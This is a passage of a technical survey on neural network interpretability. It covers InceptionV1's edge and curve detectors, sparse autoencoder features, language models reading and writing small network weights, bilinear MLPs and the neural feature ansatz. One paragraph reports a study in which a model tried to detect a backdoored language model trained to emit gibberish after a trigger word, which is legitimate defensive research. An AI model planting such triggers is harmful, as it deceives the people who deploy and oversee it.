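AlexNet, which has the fewest layers, gained accuracy with every set of filters. The deeper networks gained only a little from the richest set, and the simplest set lowered ResNet18's accuracy by almost four points. The largest drop, from 90.93% to 80.10%, came when ResNet18 trained on the closest photographs. Filters with a single phase respond weakly to edges in some positions, and the network cannot compensate because it has no access to the original image.

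The filters came before the networks' own trainable first layers, so the experiment measures the value of a fixed preprocessing step more than the value of a fixed first layer. The images had no colour, so the experiment also can't show what a network would lose without colour-contrast detectors.

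## How the next layers of InceptionV1 build curves from edges

The first five layers of InceptionV1 contain 1,056 units. Olah's group sorted them into families based on what activates each unit and which earlier and later units it connects to. One chain of families runs from the Gabor filters in the first layer to detectors for curved lines in the fifth, and these curve detectors are probably the best-studied units in the network.

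| Layer | Units | Some of the families |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (conv2d0) | 64 | Gabor filters, colour contrast |
| 2 (conv2d1) | 64 | Complex Gabor units, colour contrast |
| 3 (conv2d2) | 192 | Lines, tiny curves, corners, textures |
| 4 (mixed3a) | 256 | Curves, small circles, triangles, high-low frequency detectors |
| 5 (mixed3b) | 480 | Curves, spirals, object boundaries, fur |

### Adding filters to tolerate shifts

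A Gabor filter responds to an edge only in some positions. The second layer has complex Gabor units, which also respond most to edges at a particular angle, but their output depends much less on exactly where the edge lies or which side of it is dark. Each one adds up the outputs of several first-layer Gabor filters with similar angles, including pairs with opposite signs.

Suppose the image consists of stripes that match the filter, and we slide them by an angle $\varphi$, where 360 degrees is the distance from one bright stripe to the next. The filter's weighted sum is then proportional to $\cos\varphi$. After the ReLU, the output is $\max(\cos\varphi, 0)$ for the filter and $\max(-\cos\varphi, 0)$ for its opposite, which add up to $|\cos\varphi|$. A second pair, offset by a quarter of a cycle, adds $|\sin\varphi|$.

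| Shift of the stripes | One filter | Filter plus its opposite | Two such pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 135° | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 180° | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A shift of 180 degrees swaps bright and dark, so the opposite filter makes the response the same for both. It still leaves a gap at 90 degrees, which the second pair fills. (Real complex Gabor units are less regular than this.)

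Neuroscientists had a similar explanation for complex cells in the visual cortex, which respond to stripes at one angle wherever the stripes fall. The energy model that Adelson and Bergen proposed in 1985, which Fel, Jacobs and colleagues recall in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), squares the filters' outputs before adding them. Since $\cos^2\varphi + \sin^2\varphi = 1$, the total doesn't vary with position at all.

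### From lines to curves

The third layer's filters cover 3 by 3 positions, so its units can combine edges at different places. About a quarter of these units respond to a single line, longer than the patch of stripes a Gabor filter responds to. Others respond to corners or to very small curves, which they build from short edges at gradually changing angles. The units are not very selective, so a small curve running along the line a unit detects will still activate it moderately.

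Full curve detectors get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors. The weights between one simple curve detector and one full curve detector form a 5-by-5 grid. Olah and colleagues found that when the two detectors prefer the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The full detector's activity therefore rises when each point along the larger curve contains a small piece of curve in the right orientation. When the two detectors prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative.

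If the preferred orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger at the end of the curve where the small piece fits better. The pattern also rotates with the preferred orientation of the full detector, so someone who understands one detector mostly understands the others. These grids are calculated by multiplying two sets of weights and ignoring the ReLU between them.

### How the group tested the curve detectors

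The fifth layer has ten curve detectors, which respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Olah's group spent months on them in 2020, partly because many researchers doubted that units beyond the first layer detect anything a person could name.

Feature visualization always produced images of curves, even when the researchers also rewarded variety among the images, which should have revealed any other pattern that activated the neurons as strongly. The images also contained small lines perpendicular to the curve. The researchers offered several possible explanations for these lines but didn't favour any of them.

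**Dataset images.** One unit was active in only 11% of cases across the dataset, and strong activity was much rarer. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and unrelated images, without seeing the unit's activity. Nearly all the images that activated the unit strongly were curves, but he saw no curve in many that activated it weakly. When each level of activity is weighted by its strength and frequency, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the total.

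That is lower than one might expect from a curve detector. The group attributed much of the remainder to labelling errors, because when they visualized which fourth-layer units had contributed to the activity, they found faint curves in many of the "unrelated" images. This is plausible, but the check relies on the group's interpretation of those earlier units, so it isn't independent evidence.

Synthetic curves allow a cleaner test of the curve detectors because the experimenter knows each curve's angle and radius. Some of these curves raised a unit's activity to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The units responded to curves across a wide range of radii, whether or not the shapes were filled or coloured. They also responded partially to straight edges within a narrow range of angles, and to sharp corners when one side lay along the preferred curve. The response to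 corners grew as they were rounded off. But the detectors are fragile, since barely visible changes in angle or radius could shift their activity by several standard deviations.

As the group rotated images that activated one unit, that unit's activity fell and the next unit's rose. Together, the ten units cover most orientations, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. "Double curve" units, which respond to curves at two very different orientations, cover part of the missing range.

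**Connections to other units.** The weights from the earlier layers match the account above, and later units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use the curve detectors as expected. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand the role of many smaller weights, but conclude that anything else that activates the curve detectors must do so rarely or weakly. This seems right, because the tests could have failed in different ways.

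### Writing the weights by hand

If the group understood how the circuit works, they should be able to build one themselves. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes a network whose weights they set by hand instead of training it. Olah had presented an early version in his talk, using a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, ending in curve detectors. The artificial detectors responded to drawn curves in about the same way as the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations.

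Rohin Shah adds in the Alignment Newsletter that the person who set the weights by hand chose about 50,000 of them without looking at the trained ones. This is feasible because most of the weights are rotated copies of a few patterns, which Shah estimates reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50. He also notes that the handmade version, unlike the trained one, did not handle colours and textures well.

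The experiment is stronger evidence than a plausible diagram of the weights, because a mistake in the account would probably have produced a circuit that failed. It shows that the steps from edges to lines to curves are enough to detect drawn curves. The trained network must do something more to handle photographs, and the smaller weights that nobody has explained may contribute.

### High-low frequency detectors

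People had already found curve detectors in animals and could have guessed that an image classifier would need them. But nobody in Olah's group expected the fifteen units in the fourth layer that respond to fine texture on one side and a smooth or blurry area on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) names them after the spatial frequencies of the two sides, which are high for fine detail and low for gradual changes.

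 Typical examples are a microphone's metal grille or a hummingbird's head feathers in front of an out-of-focus background.

The weights from the third layer to these detectors show how they work. Let $W_{k,p}$ be the weight from third-layer unit $k$ at position $p$. For every one of the detectors, a sum of two terms gives a good approximation:

$$W_{k,p} \approx h_k\,s_p + l_k\,t_p.$$

The nonnegative numbers $h_k$ and $l_k$ define two groups of third-layer units, and $s_p$ and $t_p$ are the groups' weights at each position. Tests with artificial textures confirmed that one group responds to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, mostly regardless of angle. The detectors all use these two groups but arrange them differently in space.

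In a simple example of a detector, the high-frequency group has a weight of +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and the low-frequency group has the reverse. Fine texture on the left and a smooth area on the right give 1 + 1 = 2. Fine texture on both sides gives 1 − 1 = 0, and a smooth area on both sides also gives 0. A smooth area on the left and fine texture on the right give −1 − 1 = −2.

The main use of these detectors is to help units in the fifth layer respond to the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 fifth-layer units most strongly connected to the detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. Many of these eight respond to a change of texture in either direction, and combine it with edges and changes of colour. A frequency detector alone can't identify an object's boundary, because it also responds to changes of texture within a single object.

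The researchers found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. The weights also split into the same two groups in other networks. This matters because InceptionV1 connects these layers through a narrow bottleneck, which could have caused the split by itself.

### A similar pattern in mouse visual cortex

In 2020, Olah and colleagues reported that some neuroscientists thought high-low frequency detectors might be something researchers would find in artificial networks before finding it in animals. Ding, Tran and colleagues have since described mouse cells that resemble these detectors in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026).

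Researchers showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice, recorded thousands of cells in the primary visual cortex and trained a network to predict each cell's response. For each cell, they used the network to generate 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible but should all produce at least 85% of the cell's strongest predicted response. When they showed these images to the same mice, the responses averaged 75% of the response to the cell's best image.

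For many cells, one part of the image hardly changed across the 20 versions, while the other showed different pieces of the same texture. In about three quarters of the cells, the changing part contained the higher frequencies. The researchers then took photographs of birds and replaced the bird and the background with different stripes. The predictive network predicted that 99.1% of the cells would respond most to a picture with a boundary in it, and for 39.2% of the cells, the two sides of that boundary differed only in frequency.

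Ding and colleagues say that this "closely parallels" the detectors in artificial networks. The resemblance isn't complete, because the low-frequency side of a mouse cell's preferred image is a particular pattern, whereas InceptionV1's detectors combine general responses to high and low frequencies. The preference for boundaries was also found in the predictive network, not in recordings. But the mice's responses to the generated images confirm the division into two parts, which supports the 2020 suggestion much better than a visual comparison would.

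### Are the families real?

Most of the families are human categories, which Olah's group called ad hoc. The group said that some were probably real while others were only convenient. Many units in the fifth layer fit none of them well, such as those that respond to certain animal parts but also to many other things. The labels are also harder to apply in deeper layers. One unit in the sixth layer responds to the tops of cups and pans viewed at an angle, but it can be mistaken for a curve detector with odd secondary responses.

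Double curve units respond to two unrelated orientations, perhaps because the network stores two curve features in superposition. If so, a catalogue of single units will miss both features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) tested this by training sparse autoencoders on the same five layers.

Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves at orientations that no single unit covered, and so filled several of the gaps. One double curve unit split mainly into one feature for each of its two curve orientations and a third for the double curve. Gorton suspected that this third feature was an autoencoder error, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. As the penalty rose, the double curve feature weakened and the two single curve features grew stronger. A second-layer unit that the group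 had been unable to classify also split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns.

So at least some of the gaps and confusing units came from looking at one unit at a time. Gorton called the paper "a very early report" and selected the examples in it, so we can't tell from it how many of the unclassified units would split up this neatly.

Fel and colleagues argue that the new curve features are themselves fragments of something larger. A sparse autoencoder represents each feature as a single direction, so it has to divide a continuous quantity such as orientation into separate slices. They grouped directions into blocks that switch on together, and one block stayed active for curves at every orientation. As they rotated a drawn curve through an angle $\theta$, the block's contribution to the layer's activity traced a closed loop, which they broke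 down into waves:

$$m(\theta) = \sum_{\omega} \big(a_\omega \cos\omega\theta + b_\omega \sin\omega\theta\big).$$

Here $a_\omega$ and $b_\omega$ are directions in the layer's activity. The waves with $\omega = 1$, 2 and 3 accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The first distinguishes every orientation, while the second repeats every 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues use the second wave to explain why some curve units respond to opposite orientations. For example, a unit that computes $\cos\theta + 1.5\cos 2\theta$ outputs 2.5 at its preferred orientation and 0.5 at the opposite one.

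Any closed loop can be written as a sum of enough such waves, so the researchers compared theirs with a random baseline and found that it was far from random. Their method assumes that features form low-dimensional regions, and they built the same assumption into the artificial data on which it beat ordinary sparse autoencoders. But if they are right about the curves, it makes little sense to ask how many curve detectors the network has. The units and Gorton's features would be different ways of dividing up the same circle, and the gaps would be places on it where no unit happened to point.

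### Early features in newer models

Curve detectors also appear in vision transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on three such models and labelled about 6,600 features by hand. It found curve features in the second layer of a model trained on labelled photographs. Each responds to a particular angle, and together they cover the full range. In blind ratings, both the researchers and 16 non-experts judged the autoencoder features easier to interpret than single units at every layer.

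How these models divide an image affects their earliest features. One first-layer feature responds to an L-shaped corner only if the whole corner fits within a single square of the model's grid.

*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) compares four newer models without looking for individual detectors. The researchers labelled 900 images by simple properties, such as whether the texture was smooth or rough, and checked which images each layer represented most similarly. In the early layers of all four models, more than 48% of an image's nearest neighbours shared its category. That share fell considerably in the later layers of ViT and ConvNeXt, which were trained on labels, but stayed high until late in DINOv2 and iGPT, which were trained without labels. How long simple properties remain prominent therefore seems to depend on what the model learned to do.

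## Multilayer perceptrons that read game boards and digits

A multilayer perceptron is a stack of fully connected layers. Its first layer has separate weights for each input position, rather than sharing them across positions as a convolutional layer does, so it can learn where things tend to be. These weights are fairly easy to interpret when each input coordinate stands for a fixed square on a board.

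In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can work out what such a network does from its weights alone. They trained four small perceptrons to play grid versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway (in which a chicken crosses a road). They gave each network's 17,253 weights as text to OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra and asked which game the network played. Astra named all four games correctly, although it couldn't run code or the network itself. The next day, a group at the Alan Turing Institute began a three-day effort to repeat and extend the work. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) describe that effort in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*.

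The board has 10 by 10 cells and five channels, which the prompt labels as the agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. The network has 500 inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units each, and one output for each of five actions. The first layer has 500 × 32 = 16,000 weights, or 93% of the total, and each applies to a known cell and a known kind of object.

### Why the weights form a map

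The weighted sum of first-layer unit $i$ is $z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j + b_i$. If $L$ is the error that training reduces, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\cdot\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\,x_j.$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the unit's error signal, the rate at which $L$ changes as $z_i$ increases. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weight by $-\eta\,\delta_i x_j$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\delta_i = 0.5$, the weight from a cell that contains an object ($x_j = 1$) falls by 0.05, and the weight from an empty cell ($x_j = 0$) stays the same. If a cell is empty on every training board, its weights never change from their small random starting values.

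When a cell is active on every board, such as part of a fixed wall, the gradient of its weight is always $\delta_i$, which is also the gradient of the bias. The weights of all the wall cells therefore receive identical updates and together act as an extra bias.

The argument holds only if absence is coded as exactly zero. If the inputs are rescaled so that an empty cell has the value −0.1, its weights receive a gradient. Weight decay, which is common in training and shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would also move the unused weights, but only towards zero.

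To draw the map for channel $c$, one computes the overall size of the 32 weights that leave each cell $p$:

$$m_c(p) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{32} W_{i,(c,p)}^2}.$$

If the starting weights are all about 0.05 in size, an unused cell scores $0.05\sqrt{32} \approx 0.28$. If training raises half of a cell's weights to 0.5, the cell scores 2.0 and stands out.

In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) made these maps with three lines of Python. In the agent channel, the Breakout paddle appears as a row along the bottom and the Pong paddle as a column. The Pac-Man agent fills the corridors of a maze, and the Freeway chicken fills a vertical band up the middle. Goedecke thinks most people could name at least three of the games from these maps. Without tools, Astra mainly did a large amount of arithmetic.

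The map leaves out the signs of the weights and combines all the units, so it contains less information than the units' individual templates. It shows more about where things were during training than about how the network plays.

### What language models read from the weights

Goworek and colleagues showed each of the four networks three times to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each model named the game correctly all 12 times. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, which keeps the values but changes their positions, both models' accuracy fell to chance. The models must therefore have used the arrangement of the weights, not just the wording of the prompt.

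Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, counts the original result among the weaker evidence because it covers only four famous games and the channel labels reveal so much. Smaller models do worse, but some still get information from the weights. Qwen3.8-27B named the game in 50 of 132 attempts, compared with 17 of 116 on shuffled weights. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, got correct answers from it for three games after 46 to 65 minutes each. A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%.

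For a harder test, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games, two of which they had designed. They trained each network for a billion steps, and Astra read each one three times.

| Game | What Astra recovered | What Astra missed |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it | The goal on the bottom row, the moving hazards, and that "up" does nothing | That the spaceship fires the hazards |
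| Whac-A-Mole, where the agent walks to a mole and hits it with the "do nothing" action | The nine holes, the danger in some of them, and the game's name | That "do nothing" hits the mole |
| A shooter stuck on the middle row, where "up" and "down" fire at targets | The agent's single row; in one run, that the two actions fire | The firing, in the other two runs; that missed shots wrap around the board, in all three |

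Goworek and colleagues also had a Whac-A-Mole network from a much shorter training run of ten million steps, which had learned to use only six of the nine holes. Astra located the same six and described the game as a treasure hunt. This is good evidence that Astra was reading the weights, because someone guessing the game would have expected a full grid. The result also shows a limit of the gradient argument. Moles presumably appeared in all nine holes during those ten million steps, so a cell acquires large weights only if it is active and the network has learned to use it.

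Some of the missing facts may not be in the weights at all. A network can dodge bullets without representing who fired them. But the weights must encode when to whack, because the network has to select that action when the agent stands on a mole, and this selection depends on the weights of all three layers. Astra noticed that the action had the lowest bias and wrongly concluded that the agent avoids it. Astra can recover some of the missing facts, as it did in the run where it worked out the shooting. The agent never leaves its row, yet "up" and "down" both had strong, specialised weights, so Astra reasoned that they must do something other than move the agent. It gave this answer a confidence of 64%.

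When the rules didn't fit, Astra tended to name a familiar game. It called the asteroid game Frogger in all three runs, even though it described the board almost exactly. It is unclear whether this came from its expectations or from a real similarity between the layouts.

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) found a clearer case of expectations replacing evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights of small convolutional classifiers without class names or any description of the images beyond their colour channels. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, it correctly identified that the output weights separate classes 0, 1, 8 and 9 from the rest. In CIFAR-10's usual class order, these four are vehicles and the others are animals.

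Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus found the split in its new place, but it misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted because it still relied on the usual order. It also mistook a satellite-image classifier that was 99.57% accurate for a classifier of animal photographs. Most of these results come from single runs. The difference from the game networks makes sense, though, since convolutional filters contain no map of places and nobody had labelled the inputs by role.

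The same gradient argument explains a result with language models. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two small language models, one of which they had trained to produce gibberish after a trigger word. Astra identified the poisoned model in all 10 runs in which the poisoned text had been mixed in throughout training. Each time, it pointed to a few rare tokens whose embeddings had clearly changed in the poisoned model but still looked freshly initialised in the clean one. The embedding of a token that never occurs in training gets no gradient, just like the weights from a cell that is never active.

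Astra picked these tokens as the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. No run identified the real trigger or described what it did. When the poisoned text came only at the end of training, Astra picked the right model in 7 of 10 runs, which could easily be luck.

Some of what a model can read is outside the input layer. Maier recalls that Takehi and colleagues also removed the input and output layers from three small language models and asked Astra which language each had learned. Astra chose correctly among three options in all six attempts, but with confidences of only 0.48 to 0.62.

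### A network written as a program

Takehi and colleagues also had Astra write game-playing networks from scratch. Astra received a game's description and source code and returned all the weights in a single reply, again without tools. These networks have six actions, 20,486 weights, and six input channels instead of five.

Astra's original Breakout network scored 517. A network that Takehi and colleagues trained for 500 million steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method of learning from rewards, scored 25. This baseline is probably weak, because other researchers have reported 679 with tuned PPO, though their scoring may differ. Goworek and colleagues obtained networks that scored 514, 550 and 307. The networks they requested for mirrored and upside-down versions of the game, which exist nowhere else, averaged 515. Astra's network for the normal game scored almost nothing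 on either, so Astra had not simply reproduced one set of weights for all three versions.

Written and trained networks look very different from the inside:

| Breakout network | Weights in use | Median size | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Astra | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 6% | 30 | 108 |
| Trained with PPO | Nearly all | 0.08 | Below 9 |

In Astra's original network, only 815 of the 20,486 weights are non-zero, and only 6 of the 32 first-layer units do anything. Two of these track which way the ball is moving. The other four predict the column where it will land, accounting for bounces off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column, and the network ignores the bricks. The weights into the second layer are in the hundreds, so a small difference in a first-layer unit turns a second-layer unit fully on or off.

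Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Opus 5.5 to translate the network back into Python. Both could analyse the weights with code but were not allowed to run the network or simulate the game. Each produced a program that chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Over 1,000 games, the programs and the network all averaged 502.9 points. The translation worked equally well on badly playing networks made by other models, and the resulting programs reproduced those networks' mistakes.

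The networks are easy to translate because they seem to have begun as programs. Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, wrote a Python program that scored 580 at Breakout, but the network it wrote scored only 31. It could write the strategy as code but had trouble putting it into weights. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) proposes that models first work out a symbolic solution and then express it as a network. The paper found a similar pattern in 21 networks that a model had written for language tasks, where 99% of the parameters were exactly zero and 95% of the nonzero ones were small integers or powers of two.

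The exact translation shows that a perceptron can be completely readable, but it is weak evidence about trained networks. *Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can repair trained networks. One agent planted two or three bugs in each of 42 public networks with up to 230 million parameters, changing at most 3% of the weights. Other agents then had 25 minutes and 50 runs of the network to restore its performance, without any hint that it had been tampered with. The best agent, which used GPT-6.2 Astra, recovered 80% of the lost performance on average, and most models recovered between 10% and 38%. Agents usually located the bugs, but they often undid a correct repair because it had not yet improved the score. Finding damage in a trained network is easier than explaining the whole network, and the agents had evidence from the 50 runs as well as from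 the weights.

### Trained units that mix their inputs

People who write weights by hand usually give each unit one job, but training doesn't require this. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, provides an example small enough to check on paper. The networks receive a point $(x, y)$ and say which quadrant of the plane it lies in. In one handmade network, the first layer has four ReLU units that keep the coordinates apart:

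$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ -1 & 0\\ 0 & -1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The units respond to positive $x$, negative $x$, negative $y$ and positive $y$. For the point (2, −0.5), in the lower right quadrant, they output 2, 0, 0.5 and 0. The second-layer unit for that quadrant has weights of 1 on its two matching inputs and −1.25 on the other two, so it outputs 2.5. The unit for the upper right quadrant outputs only 2 − 1.25 × 0.5 = 1.375. The network classifies every test point correctly.

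Another handmade network has only three first-layer units, which compute ReLU($x+y$), ReLU($-x+y$) and ReLU($-x-y$). Each unit represents one quadrant, and low activity in all three is meant to indicate the lower right quadrant. For the same point, the units output 1.5, 0 and 0. The second layer uses these outputs as the scores for their quadrants and gives the lower right quadrant a score of 2 minus their sum, or 0.5, so the network wrongly chooses the upper right. Errors like this reduce its accuracy to 86.6%.

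Bleher also trained one network of each size. The one with four first-layer units was 99.7% accurate, and two of its units mix the coordinates even though it had enough units to keep them separate. The one with three was 99.9% accurate, much better than its handmade counterpart, and only one of its units mixes the coordinates. As with the logical formulas of Adler and colleagues, mixing is not just a result of having too few units.

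Whether a unit counts as mixed also depends on the choice of axes. After a 45-degree rotation, $x+y$ is a single coordinate up to a scale factor, while $x$ is a mixture of both coordinates. The original axes are the natural choice for this task because they separate the quadrants. In a board game, the cells are a convenient choice, but a unit that responds to several cells is not necessarily mixing features that the network should keep separate. It may respond to a single arrangement of pieces.

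### Handwritten digits

Hand-designed networks are well suited to games with a short list of rules. Handwritten digits have no such rules, so MNIST, a dataset of digit images, is a useful comparison. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so a fully connected unit in the first layer has 784 weights, which can be displayed as an image.

The simplest reasonable classifier averages all the training images of each digit and gives a new image the label of the closest average. Let $\mu_k$ be the average image of digit $k$. The squared distance to it is

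$$\|x-\mu_k\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2\,\mu_k\cdot x + \|\mu_k\|^2.$$

The first term is the same for every digit, so the closest average is the one with the largest value of $\mu_k\cdot x - \tfrac12\|\mu_k\|^2$. A single layer of ten units can compute these values, with the average images as its weights. It reaches 82.0% accuracy in tests by Goworek and colleagues.

They also asked Astra to write a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 32 units in one reply, without seeing any images. The first layer detects ink in certain regions, strokes, bars and the insides of loops. The second compares the results with several imagined ways of drawing each digit. The three networks averaged 49.6% accuracy, doing fairly well on 0s and 1s but recognising only 17% to 23% of the 9s. Networks that Astra wrote for digits turned on their side did about as well on those digits (49.4%), but scored only 18% to 22%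 on upright ones. Like the results for the Breakout variants, this result is evidence against simple recall.

Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 much more help. The model wrote code to set the 5,994 weights of a small convolutional network and could revise the code up to 50 times. After each attempt, it received counts of how many images of each digit the network had mistaken for each other digit. The rules forbade fitting and automated search.

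| Classifier | What its maker could use | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron written by Astra | No images | 46.0–55.7% |
| Average-image templates | Training images | 82.0% |
| Convolutional network written by Fable 5.2 | Errors on 10,000 images, 50 rounds | 88.3–91.3% |
| Trained perceptron | 60,000 training images | 96.7% |

In the run that Toumbourou follows most closely, the first layer began as a set of line detectors at four angles, much like the hand-designed filters of older image software, and the first attempt scored 71%. Fable later turned to measuring the training images, which took 22 to 27 of the 50 rounds in each run, and eventually rebuilt the classifier from the results. The final scores therefore depend heavily on information from the data, even though no gradient changed the weights. The model and the architecture also differ from Astra's, so the gap of about 40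 points between Fable and Astra can't be attributed to feedback alone.

The gradient argument also applies to digits. The margins of the images are blank, so if blank is coded as zero and training has no weight decay, the edges of every first-layer template keep their random initial values. This noise shows only which pixels were blank in every training image, though someone viewing the weights as an image might look for more meaning in it.

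### Bilinear perceptrons

Ordinary perceptrons are hard to read beyond the first layer because of the nonlinear function between layers, which a product of weight matrices ignores. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, avoid the problem by changing the network. A bilinear layer gives each unit two weight vectors, $u_i$ and $v_i$, and multiplies the two weighted sums. Without biases, output $k$ is

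$$y_k = \sum_i p_{ki}\,(u_i\cdot x)(v_i\cdot x) = x^\top B_k\,x, \qquad B_k = \tfrac12\sum_i p_{ki}\,(u_iv_i^\top + v_iu_i^\top),$$

where $p_{ki}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to output $k$. The matrix $B_k$ has one number for every pair of pixels and describes the output exactly. Because it is symmetric, one can split it into eigenvectors $e_m$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_m$:

$$y_k = \sum_m \lambda_m\,(e_m\cdot x)^2.$$

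Each eigenvector has one entry per input pixel, so it can be displayed as an image. An input image that matches the eigenvector raises the output if the eigenvalue is positive and lowers the output if it is negative.

Take a single unit with $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$, so that the output is the product of two pixels, $x_1x_2$. The eigenvectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalues of 0.5 and −0.5, and the formula becomes

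$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

The first part rewards pixels that are bright together, and the second penalises any difference between them.

Pearce and colleagues found interpretable structure in a small number of eigenvectors in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), describes the top eigenvectors for MNIST digits as largely interpretable. Digit models also performed well without the components that had small eigenvalues. This is more convincing than images of the eigenvectors alone, because it shows that the remaining components account for most of the models' performance.

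The pictures are harder to interpret than ordinary templates because the square gives an eigenvector and its negative the same effect. *Weight-based Decomposition* notes signs that the positive and negative parts of one eigenvector show the same digit in different orientations. The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can always be chosen at right angles, but a network's features need not be at right angles, so the eigendecomposition may divide a feature unnaturally.

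The method works only for bilinear layers, and most existing networks use other kinds of layer. *Weight-based Decomposition* reports that further training can convert a language model to bilinear layers and still bring it to the error expected of a pretrained bilinear model. The converted model's weights would describe that model exactly, but not necessarily the original.

### Weights and the average gradient

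The weight map of a game network shows which cells have large weights, which is not quite the same as which cells affect the output. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) proposes a general link between the two, known as the neural feature ansatz. (Beaglehole and colleagues later applied the idea to patches of images in convolutional networks.) For a network $f$ with first-layer weights $W$, it can be written as

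$$W^\top W \;\propto\; G^{\alpha}, \qquad G = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla f(x_k)\,\nabla f(x_k)^\top.$$

$G$ is the average gradient outer product over the training examples $x_k$. Each diagonal entry is the average squared effect of one input, and the off-diagonal entries show which inputs affect the output together. The $j$th diagonal entry of $W^\top W$ is $\sum_i W_{ij}^2$, the square of the weight map's value at input $j$. If the relation holds, the map contains information about the network's sensitivity to each input as well as about where objects appeared.

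A linear network shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose the output is $f(x) = AWx$, with $A$ as the second layer's weights. The gradients are the same for every input, and adding up the outer products over all outputs gives $G = W^\top A^\top A W$. If the two layers start out balanced, which means $A^\top A = WW^\top$, training in very small steps keeps them so. Then

$$G = W^\top WW^\top W = (W^\top W)^2,$$

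and so $W^\top W = G^{1/2}$. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved this case in 2024. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, extended it to linear networks with $L$ layers, where the exponent is $1/L$. They also showed that weight decay eventually produces the relation if the layers are not balanced at the start.

Because of the exponent, a linear network's weight map makes the inputs' effects look more alike than they are, and more so in a deeper network. If the output is four times as sensitive to one input as to another, and each affects it separately, the map shows a ratio of 2 to 1 in a two-layer network and only 1.4 to 1 in a four-layer network. The order of the inputs is right in both cases.

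For nonlinear networks, the support is partly theoretical and partly empirical. The 2022 paper proves the relation in several restricted settings, including some where only the first layer trains and others where the layers train one after another and the gradients satisfy an added assumption. The relation does not hold for every set of weights. For example, if the first-layer weights are random and never trained, $W^\top W$ has the highest possible rank, while the outer product of a single gradient has rank one.

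In trained networks the match is usually good but imperfect. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) studies networks that add modulo a prime. It uses an exponent of 1/2 and describes the cosine similarity between the two sides as typically high but below 1. The similarity depends on the starting weights, the architecture, the data and the training procedure.

Tansley and colleagues also give examples of networks with nonlinear units that fit their training data arbitrarily well but violate the relation. Good performance therefore doesn't guarantee that a network's large first-layer weights mark the inputs its output is most sensitive to. A researcher with access to the network and its data can check this by computing $G$ directly.

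## A small network that learns to add modulo a prime

Some inputs, unlike a game board, have no layout for a first layer to preserve. Adding modulo $p$ means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by $p$, much as people do with the hours on a clock. With $p = 7$, for example, 3 + 5 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to do this with $p = 113$.

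Each number enters the network as a one-hot vector with 113 entries. These vectors are all equally far apart, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes between 4 and 6. Any structure among the numbers has to come from the weights, starting with the embedding, which has 128 coordinates for each number.

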